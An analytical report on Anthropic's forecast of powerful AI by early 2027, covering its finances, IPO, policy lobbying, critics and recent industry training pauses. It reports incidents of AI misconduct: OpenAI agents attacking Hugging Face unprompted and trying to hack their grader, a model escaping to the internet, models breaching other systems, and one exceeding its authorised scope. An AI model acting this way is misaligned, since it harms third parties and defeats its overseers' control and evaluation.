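If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year for good, its money would last until roughly the middle of 2030, even if it cancelled nothing and raised no more. Judging by the third quarter, its costs other than compute come to about $22 billion a year in cash. It would then lose about $24 billion in the first year and about $70 billion in each year after that. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its share of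 the November listing at about $79 billion. This estimate is rough, but it supports Amodei's claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in financial trouble, so he did not stake the company on powerful AI arriving in 2027.

### When did it place the orders?

Because of the 12-to-18-month lead time, Anthropic had to book most of its capacity for the forecast window well in advance, between the spring of 2025 and March 2026. It published its forecast, worded as "we expect", at the start of that booking period. Yet its purchase commitments, excluding leases, were only $55 billion at the end of 2025. By September 2026 they had reached $314 billion.

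Anthropic's heaviest buying came in 2026, and by the usual lead time most of it was for capacity in 2027 and early 2028. That timing fits the later dates Amodei gave Patel, but it fits equally well with a company that had just grown its revenue fourteenfold and run out of chips.

Other companies spent more than Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists the capital spending that Anthropic's larger rivals planned for 2026, including $200 billion at Amazon and up to $185 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI had commitments of $1.4 trillion in late 2025. Amazon rents much of its capacity to others, so it can justify building that capacity without any view on powerful AI. If a company's spending showed how soon it expected powerful AI, Anthropic would have looked like one of the more sceptical companies in the industry for most of the period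 since its forecast.

Some of the money Anthropic spends also comes from the suppliers it pays. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. People usually trust a promise more when it is expensive to keep, but a promise to spend money with a supplier costs less when the supplier provides part of the money.

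### The listing

Investors also had a chance to price the forecast in November. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company gave a briefing on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, the figures under discussion were $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers.

Demand for the offering was still strong, at more than $500 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and that they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. The underwriters then bought extra shares, which raised the proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. On 24 November the shares closed at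 $81.91, below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

That valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. Investors who pay this much expect rapid growth, though not necessarily powerful AI. Suppose they want the company to double in value to $3 trillion by the end of 2030, and that investors will then value it at five times its yearly revenue. Anthropic would need revenue of $600 billion a year, about nine times the present rate. To reach that, it would have to grow about 65% a year, far more slowly than it has so far.

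The fall in Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence against the forecast. Technology shares were falling generally, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also mentions rising interest rates, the cost of data centres and cheaper competing models. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price in 2012, on their second day of trading.

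The Straits Times also reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the debut. These sales are weak evidence that they doubt the forecast. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth some $150 billion at the offer price, so if their stakes are similar, each of the two sold little more than 1% of theirs. Almost anyone would sell that much after years of holding shares they couldn't easily sell, even if they believed the forecast.

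### What would tell the explanations apart?

Anthropic might spend heavily because it expects powerful AI soon or because customers are waiting. How it divides its chips when it has too few for both customers and researchers should show which. If its leaders expected powerful AI within months, they would probably turn customers away and give the chips to research, because getting there first would be worth far more than a quarter's sales. Leaders who were following demand would probably serve the customers instead.

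In his examples, Amodei split computing power evenly between research and serving customers, but he refused to give Patel Anthropic's real numbers. In the third quarter, the company paid high prices for extra capacity to meet customer demand. That purchase looks like a response to demand, although it may also have let researchers keep the chips they had. Anthropic also delayed a training run over security concerns, which makes its research spending even harder to interpret.

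The SpaceXAI agreements could provide a clearer test in the spring of 2027. If sales growth weakens and Anthropic keeps paying $3.1 billion a month so that its researchers can use the capacity, its leaders probably expect a major advance soon. If sales growth weakens and Anthropic gives notice to end the agreements, they were buying the capacity for customers. If sales stay strong, Anthropic will keep the chips whatever its leaders expect, so outsiders won't be able to infer their expectations from that decision.

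Amodei's caution also has two possible explanations. He may be unsure when powerful AI will arrive, or how fast customers will pay for it. To tell which, one would need to see how much compute Anthropic orders after its leaders say they have powerful AI but before the revenue follows. If their main worry was the date, they should immediately order as much as suppliers can build. If they still hold back, their worry was how fast customers would pay, as Amodei told Patel. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to report its finances every quarter, so a sudden jump in its commitments would become public within months.

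## How the forecast was used in policy, and the political reaction

Since March 2025, Anthropic has cited the approach of powerful AI when asking governments to test AI models, restrict chip exports, build more power stations and, most recently, block the release of dangerous models. Most of these requests would still make sense if powerful AI arrived several years after early 2027. Critics, including a former AI adviser to President Trump, say the company uses fear to get rules that favour it. Anthropic would profit from some of its requests, though some of its policies have cost it money, and neither fact shows whether the date is right.

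### What Anthropic asked the White House for

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the administration to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and made requests in six areas. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much each request depends on powerful AI arriving soon.

| Area | Main requests | Dependence on an early date |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Keep the government's AI Safety Institute; write national security tests; give testers classified computing facilities and expert staff | Low |
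| Export controls | Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China; require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips; let fewer chips through without review; fund enforcement | High |
| Security at AI companies | Share intelligence about threats; speed up security clearances; set new standards for protecting models from theft | Moderate |
| Energy | Build 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027; speed up permits | High |
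| Government use of AI | Find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it | Low |
| Economic data | Add questions about AI to Census Bureau surveys; study how AI might change the tax base | Moderate |

Only the energy request has a deadline. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and that the leading American developers together would need tens of gigawatts. If the company's forecast is right, power stations finished in late 2027 would be too late to train the first powerful AI, but its developer would need them to run millions of copies of it. If powerful AI didn't arrive until 2032, ordinary demand for AI could take up much of the electricity in the meantime, since Anthropic's customers already want more computing than it booked for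 them.

Anthropic based the testing request largely on models that already existed. It had found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic expected dramatic advances in biology and hacking within two to four years but did not yet ask for compulsory tests. It argued that officials first needed the means to gather and judge the evidence.

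The economic surveys are a cheap precaution. To measure how AI changes people's work, the Census Bureau has to start asking about it before the change happens. If the change comes late, the government has only paid for some extra questions.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in a June 2025 *New York Times* article, quoted in Quartz, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could "change the world, fundamentally, within two years" (also quoted in Fortune, 2025), and that in ten years "all bets are off". Two years from the article is June 2027, shortly after the window on Anthropic's website.

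Amodei's argument against the ban doesn't depend on powerful AI arriving by early 2027. The ban would have lasted until 2035, so it would have been risky if powerful AI had a good chance of arriving before then. Ryan Greenblatt gave early 2027 only a 6% chance but thought powerful AI more likely than not within ten years. Someone who accepts those odds could reject Anthropic's forecast and still agree with Amodei about the ban. Amodei also objected that Congress was offering no national rules to replace the state ones, which is a problem regardless of any forecast.

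Amodei (2025) points out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote is poor evidence that senators believed his forecast, because a senator could oppose the ban simply to protect states' powers.

Anthropic then supported state laws that require AI companies to disclose more about safety. It backed California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures, as well as New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois' SB 315. Amodei later said he had wanted disclosure before stricter rules because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work.

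### Chips and China

In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, repeated to a Senate subcommittee that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". His written testimony in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) uses this forecast to argue against selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies made far more of them. He considered access to such chips and the tools for making them the main factor that could let China catch up, and the main one Washington could control.

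The May 2026 paper on competition with China sets a tighter deadline. Anthropic reasons there as follows:

1. Compute matters most for building advanced AI, and America and its allies have far more of it. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.
2. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods. As AI takes over more of the research, the advantage grows.
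3. If Washington acts now, it may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.
4. Democracies with such a lead could set the rules for using the technology.

Anthropic thought people would probably look back on 2026 as America's chance to pull well ahead of China in AI. The Decoder conveyed this urgency in the title of its article, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

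Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the deadline in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028, and joked that this technology is always two years away from being two years away. He also argued that whether the controls are worth having depends on the date. They slow China today, but they may push it to build its own advanced chips, which would make later controls useless. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, slowing China today matters less and losing the later controls matters more.

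Whether the controls are worth having depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose they bring a benefit *B* if it arrives within ten years and do harm *C* if it arrives later. They are worth having if the chance of arrival within ten years is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is half as large as the benefit, that chance has to be above one-third. A reader who shares Greenblatt's odds would then still favour the controls, while someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s would oppose them. Ding's objection is a good reply to Anthropic's claim that 2026 is the decisive year, but it defeats the case for controls only if powerful AI is much further off than most people in this debate think.

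Anthropic's argument also requires armies to adopt AI quickly. The company wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Three months earlier, Amodei had told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might not come until five years after a country of geniuses existed, because organisations adopt technology slowly. Both could be true, since a government can order its army to use a tool, while Anthropic has to persuade thousands of companies. But Ding's research found that armies took decades to adapt to electricity.

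Ding conceded that self-improving AI might spread faster than electricity did, but one reader of his newsletter complained that he gave this possibility a single sentence. METR's October assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes such a brief treatment harder to justify.

### From disclosure to binding tests

In his June 2026 essay Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft as safe to fly:

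- Developers of models above a set amount of compute would have to let a qualified outside body test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds. The law would have to prevent officials from using this power to favour or punish particular companies.
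- Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would carry out the tests.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious safety incidents.

Amodei based part of his case on what AI could already do. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which he took as proof that AI now mattered to national security. That argument would hold even if powerful AI were 20 years away.

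Amodei used the forecast to argue that Congress should hurry. Passing a law can take several years, and he thought AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in that time. If a law takes three years and powerful AI is two years away, the law will come a year late, but if powerful AI is eight years away, Congress could study the risks for five years and then write a better law. He thought the policies governments had begun to adopt were at least a year behind the technology, and that the most powerful systems might eventually need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

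### What governments did

State governments and the Senate gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on disclosure. The federal response to its other requests has been mixed. By December 2025 the Trump administration had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, a decision Chhabra welcomed. In June 2026 two bills to tighten export controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, were still pending. According to Anthropic's *Policy*, the company submits its models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release. Trump also signed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI, but Amodei thought it should go further.

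In June 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest leading models, as Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not say what the concern was. Anthropic disputed the order, and the restriction was temporary. The order was one way of treating powerful AI as a national asset, which Anthropic had asked officials to do fifteen months earlier.

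Trump has rejected any deliberate slowdown, saying in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Sacks and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public. He claimed that Anthropic was frightening officials into adopting rules that only it could easily meet, which would shut out startups and freely available models. A month earlier, TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration* had reported that he regarded Anthropic as one of the "AI doomers" slowing progress, and that he distrusted it for hiring three officials from the Biden administration.

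*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic. Amodei published a long reply on 21 October. *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes how much he stressed his agreement with the administration. He answered the charge by saying that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers and would gain nothing by harming them. He also preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

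The exemption is generous enough that the law would not have applied to Anthropic in 2024, the year before he wrote, when its revenue was $386 million. A law that exempts companies of that size is unlikely to crush startups.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks said a regulator would make models queue for approval, as Americans do for driving licences, while China carried on without such limits. Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. But he accepted that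 large companies find it easier to comply with regulation.

If the tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03% of revenue at Anthropic, which now earns about $68 billion a year, and 3.3% at a company that earns $600 million. The exemption protects startups, but a company just above the revenue threshold would bear a burden more than 100 times as heavy relative to revenue. This matters little under SB 53, which mainly requires publication. It could matter under the binding tests that Amodei proposed in June, though a company that can afford to train a model above the compute threshold is unlikely to be small.

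The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wilcox (2026) argues in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a hostile opinion piece on the conservative site The Blaze, that Anthropic depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, and so casts suspicion on free alternatives. The March 2025 submission gives this some support, because Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". People in any country can copy a model once it is online, so restricting its export would in practice ban its publication. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room" for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Under mandatory testing, however, such models would probably face a stricter standard, because nobody can recall one after release.

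The charge of regulatory capture reflects a disagreement about who should control AI. Sacks wrote that he and his allies consider frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei considers it "too powerful to distribute". Both positions assume that AI will be very powerful, so a reader can agree with Sacks about control and still think Amodei's date is right.

### The Pentagon and the prospectus

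Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk to its supply chain. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

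The August ruling links the dispute to the company's public positions, but the forecast played no visible part in it. Anthropic had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so the episode shows that the company will sometimes accept large losses to keep a policy.

According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that officials may again single it out because of its views on AI safety. It said this could mean investigations, uneven enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. It nevertheless plans to keep campaigning on AI policy.

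Anthropic's political trouble comes from the left as well as the right. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, written shortly before the November midterm elections, reports that candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres by August. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, wanted to pause AI model training altogether. Critics in the technology industry partly blame Amodei for the public mood. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei's warnings had fuelled opposition to data centres. Kahn quotes Amodei's answer that the real cause is "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the promised benefits.

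### Is the forecast lobbying or marketing?

A company that wanted favourable rules or publicity would behave differently in some ways from one that believed its forecast. The table compares the two.

| What to check | If Anthropic wants favourable rules or publicity | If it believes the forecast | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small American rivals | Seeks rules that burden them | Aims the rules at the most capable models | Supported exemptions by revenue and by compute |
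| Chinese and open-weight rivals | Seeks restrictions on them | Also seeks restrictions, for reasons of security | Asked for chip controls and export limits on some model weights |
| Its own sales | Avoids sacrifices | Accepts some sacrifices | Gave up Chinese-owned customers and risked its federal business |
| Government purchases | Asks for more | May ask for more | Asked for AI throughout the federal government |
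| Confidence towards officials | Sounds surer than it is | States its real odds | Told the White House and the Senate that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029 |

The second and fourth rows don't help us choose between the explanations, because both explanations predict the same behaviour there. They show that Anthropic would profit from much of its programme. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies that sell cheap models. If the government had added AI to every federal task that involves text, Anthropic would have gained a very large customer, and by October 2025 it was already offering Claude to federal agencies for $1.

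The third row is evidence against pure self-interest as the motive. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from being customers, wherever they operate. Amodei said this cost significant short-term revenue, though he gave no figure. Three months later Chhabra asked Congress to consider a similar restriction on all developers of leading models. That would stop Anthropic's rivals from picking up the customers it had turned away, but a company that sincerely believed such sales were dangerous would make the same request.

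The last row counts against Anthropic because, in trying to persuade officials, the company presented a likely event as certain. Amodei's own estimates two months after the Senate hearing imply a chance of very roughly one-half to two-thirds that powerful AI will arrive before Trump's term ends, but the company didn't give officials any such odds.

The State of AI, a small news site, suggests judging Anthropic's warnings by what it tells investors. The site argues that talk of catastrophe has carried little risk for Anthropic and has helped it stand out as the responsible company. Managers are legally liable for what they tell investors in a prospectus, and Anthropic repeated in its own that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say about danger, but it is weaker than it looks because companies also list every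 risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning also doesn't address when powerful AI will arrive.

Frightening forecasts are an odd way to market a product to the public, as Baker's complaint suggests. They are more likely to attract investors and job applicants. Goldstein, an outside security expert who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Anthropic was right to warn about AI that builds its own successors, and that it had understated the risks.

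The most plausible reading is that Anthropic's leaders really expect powerful AI soon, ask for some things that would also make them money, and speak more firmly when they want something from the government.

### Motive and accuracy

A self-interested forecast can still be right. Anthropic's March 2025 submission contains other predictions that supported its policy proposals, and some of them can already be checked. Anthropic predicted dramatic advances in fields such as hacking within two to four years, which helped its case for more testing. Thirteen months later, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of software flaws. Anthropic also wrote that 2025 would probably bring the first visible, large-scale effects of AI on the economy, which helped its case for better data. That prediction was too early, at least for jobs, since the company's own head of economics still saw no significant effect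 on them in July 2026.

Anthropic made both predictions in the same document, with the same reasons to exaggerate, but the one about software flaws did much better than the one about employers. The difference was that Anthropic could see how fast its models were learning to find flaws, but not how quickly employers would change. Whether powerful AI arrives by early 2027 depends mostly on what models can do, which Anthropic is better placed to judge, though the definition of powerful AI requires far more than skill at hacking.

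## Judging a forecast whose author asks for a slowdown

In September 2026, just before the forecast window opened, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. This makes his forecast harder to judge. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the deadline, that would count against the forecast if progress was slower than Anthropic claimed, but not if developers held back. The slowdowns documented so far amount to weeks, enough to move a July 2027 deadline to about mid-August.

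### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

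He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

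Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). He now believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected stopping or pausing AI, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that it would apply only to companies at the frontier:

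1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Models undergo the compulsory outside tests that he proposed in June, but regulators can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself.
5. Regulators stop models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he suggests no specific levels.

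The proposed waiting period bears most directly on the forecast. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that today's AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. A system that met his definition of powerful AI probably could, so his statement implies that powerful AI had not arrived by the end of November.

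Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and is moving over 100 more. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

### What the companies have slowed down

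Anthropic's largest documented delay moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

In October, The Indian Express (2026) had reported from the share prospectus that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to guard against theft. This is almost certainly the same delay, since the stage of training and the main reason match, so it should count only once. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models got into other organisations' systems. It wrote in a post on 31 August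 that it had paused the training environments for several weeks.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, announced that OpenAI would pause some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

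Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Users got GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

| Company | What it slowed | Length | Could this delay powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its leading models | Two weeks in the summer | Yes |
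| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Under seven weeks, ending on 28 August | Yes, but it overlaps with the two-week pause |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Yes |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a later version came out on 17 November | No |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks in the summer | Slightly |
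| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Yes |
| Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | No end date | No |

Delayed releases don't count because the forecast concerns when powerful AI exists, not when the public can use it.

### Is the slowdown genuine?

The call to slow down came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that the company was already preparing its share offering when the September essay appeared. Part 2 followed 11 days after the listing. A company that warns its product may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product will be very powerful, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Part 2. Share prices move for many reasons, but the proposed slowdown evidently didn't alarm investors.

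One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. That is possible, but Anthropic had already given security as the reason in its prospectus, where a false statement would expose it to lawsuits. The company also warned investors that stronger safeguards could delay new models and weaken its competitive position, even though such a warning tends to discourage people from buying shares.

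This dispute matters more to the forecast than Amodei's motives do. If technical problems would have kept the training run from starting in November anyway, the six weeks count as ordinary slow progress, and Anthropic should get no extra time to meet its forecast.

Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In June the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and METR later found that its progress had roughly doubled in a year. Diario TI reports that a draft law from Anthropic, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas in Part 2 Amodei wants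 states to be free to go further than federal law. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, replied to such criticism, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her answer is consistent with the essays, but with it she also concedes that development is continuing.

Even a sincere slowdown at one company might change little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies were making only one-off decisions to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that, apart from letting evaluators in, the company won't pace itself unless the whole industry does.

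Amodei agrees that voluntary action isn't enough, which is why he wants a law. But he calls six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks good practices spread, since other companies copy whatever attracts job candidates to Anthropic. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, though that is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a training run.

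If the critics are right that the slowdown is mostly talk, Anthropic has even less of an excuse should powerful AI arrive late.

### Moving the deadline fairly

The forecast can be restated as a conditional claim that if leading developers had kept working at full speed, at least one would have had powerful AI by 1 July 2027, the deadline Greenblatt proposed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines holding back as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, a pause counts as holding back only if it changes when such AI is developed.

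A complete stop of six weeks delays every later milestone by six weeks, even if progress was accelerating, because the work resumes where it left off. A partial stop usually causes a shorter delay. Anthropic postponed one very large training run and continued other research, so six weeks is a high estimate of its delay so far.

The delay to the first powerful AI can be shorter still, because another company may get there first. Suppose, for example, that at full speed Anthropic would have built it on 1 July and OpenAI on 15 July. Anthropic loses 42 days and OpenAI loses 25, its two-week pause plus the 11 days. Anthropic then builds it on 12 August and OpenAI on 9 August, so powerful AI arrives 39 days late. If Google never paused and built it on 20 July, the delay would be only 19 days.

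The 14-day wait adds very little delay. If a new model lets researchers work *r* times as fast as the previous one, waiting *w* days to use it delays their work by *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days. If *r* is 1.2, the 14-day wait causes a delay of just over two days, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would cause a delay of 15. If *r* is 2, the 90-day wait would cause a delay of 45 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

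On the evidence so far, a judge should add at most six weeks, which moves the deadline to 12 August 2027. Anthropic's pause of training environments in the summer doesn't justify adding another four weeks, which would move the deadline to 9 September. METR's estimate of a doubled pace includes models that Anthropic finished between July and October, so the pause can't have held the company back much.

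The table applies the revised deadline to some possible outcomes.

| What happens | Deadline of 1 July 2027 | Deadline adjusted for pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A model meets all of Greenblatt's tests on 20 June | True | True |
| A model meets them on 1 August | False | True |
| A model meets them on 1 November | False | False |
| Anthropic delays its training run by four more weeks, and a model meets the tests on 1 September | False | True, because the deadline moves to 9 September |
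| A law stops all frontier training from March 2027 to March 2028 | False | No verdict |

A year-long stop should cancel the test, because extending the deadline by a year would give Anthropic too much time. Companies would keep building data centres and studying their existing models during the stop, so they would restart with more compute and knowledge than before. Judges could still compare progress before the stop with what the forecast required.

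Pauses also can't explain failures that came before them. The earliest pause in the table followed the July 2026 attack, and by then AI had probably missed the reliability part of Greenblatt's June checkpoint. If powerful AI is late because it was behind in June, the pauses explain only the last few weeks of the delay.

A six-week difference would rarely change the verdict anyway. On the shorter reading of Amodei's February estimate, powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years. If the chance is the same each month, the probability is about 38% by 1 July 2027 and 40% by 12 August.

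Anthropic can push back the adjusted deadline by delaying its own work, so the judge should still require documented dates and reasons for each delay. Moving staff to safety work may also slow the company, but nobody has published an estimate of how much, so for now the judge should not extend the deadline for it.

### Models the public cannot see

Powerful AI could exist before outsiders know about it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources, published on 24 November. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

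Judging from public models alone can already give the wrong answer. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its internal models are included. The Indian Express reports that one of them, which METR calls Model 2, finished training in July. It was still unreleased at least three months later, when METR published its findings on 5 November.

A verdict in August 2027 should therefore be provisional. The AI would still have to exist by the deadline, but evidence that it did could arrive later. If the delay for Model 2 is typical, outsiders should wait until at least the end of 2027 to settle the question. Public models that obviously fell short would still be good evidence that the forecast had failed, unless there were signs that the companies had something much better.

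Embedded evaluators could shorten that wait. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. In principle they could establish:

- when a model finished training and what it could do at that point;
- how much of the company's AI research it was doing without people;
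- when each pause began and ended, and which work continued meanwhile;
- whether a delayed training run had been ready to start.

Evaluators could publish the answers to these questions without revealing how the company trains its models, which would avoid the redactions that weakened METR's October assessment. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well before the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it, so their reports need not be redacted in the same way.

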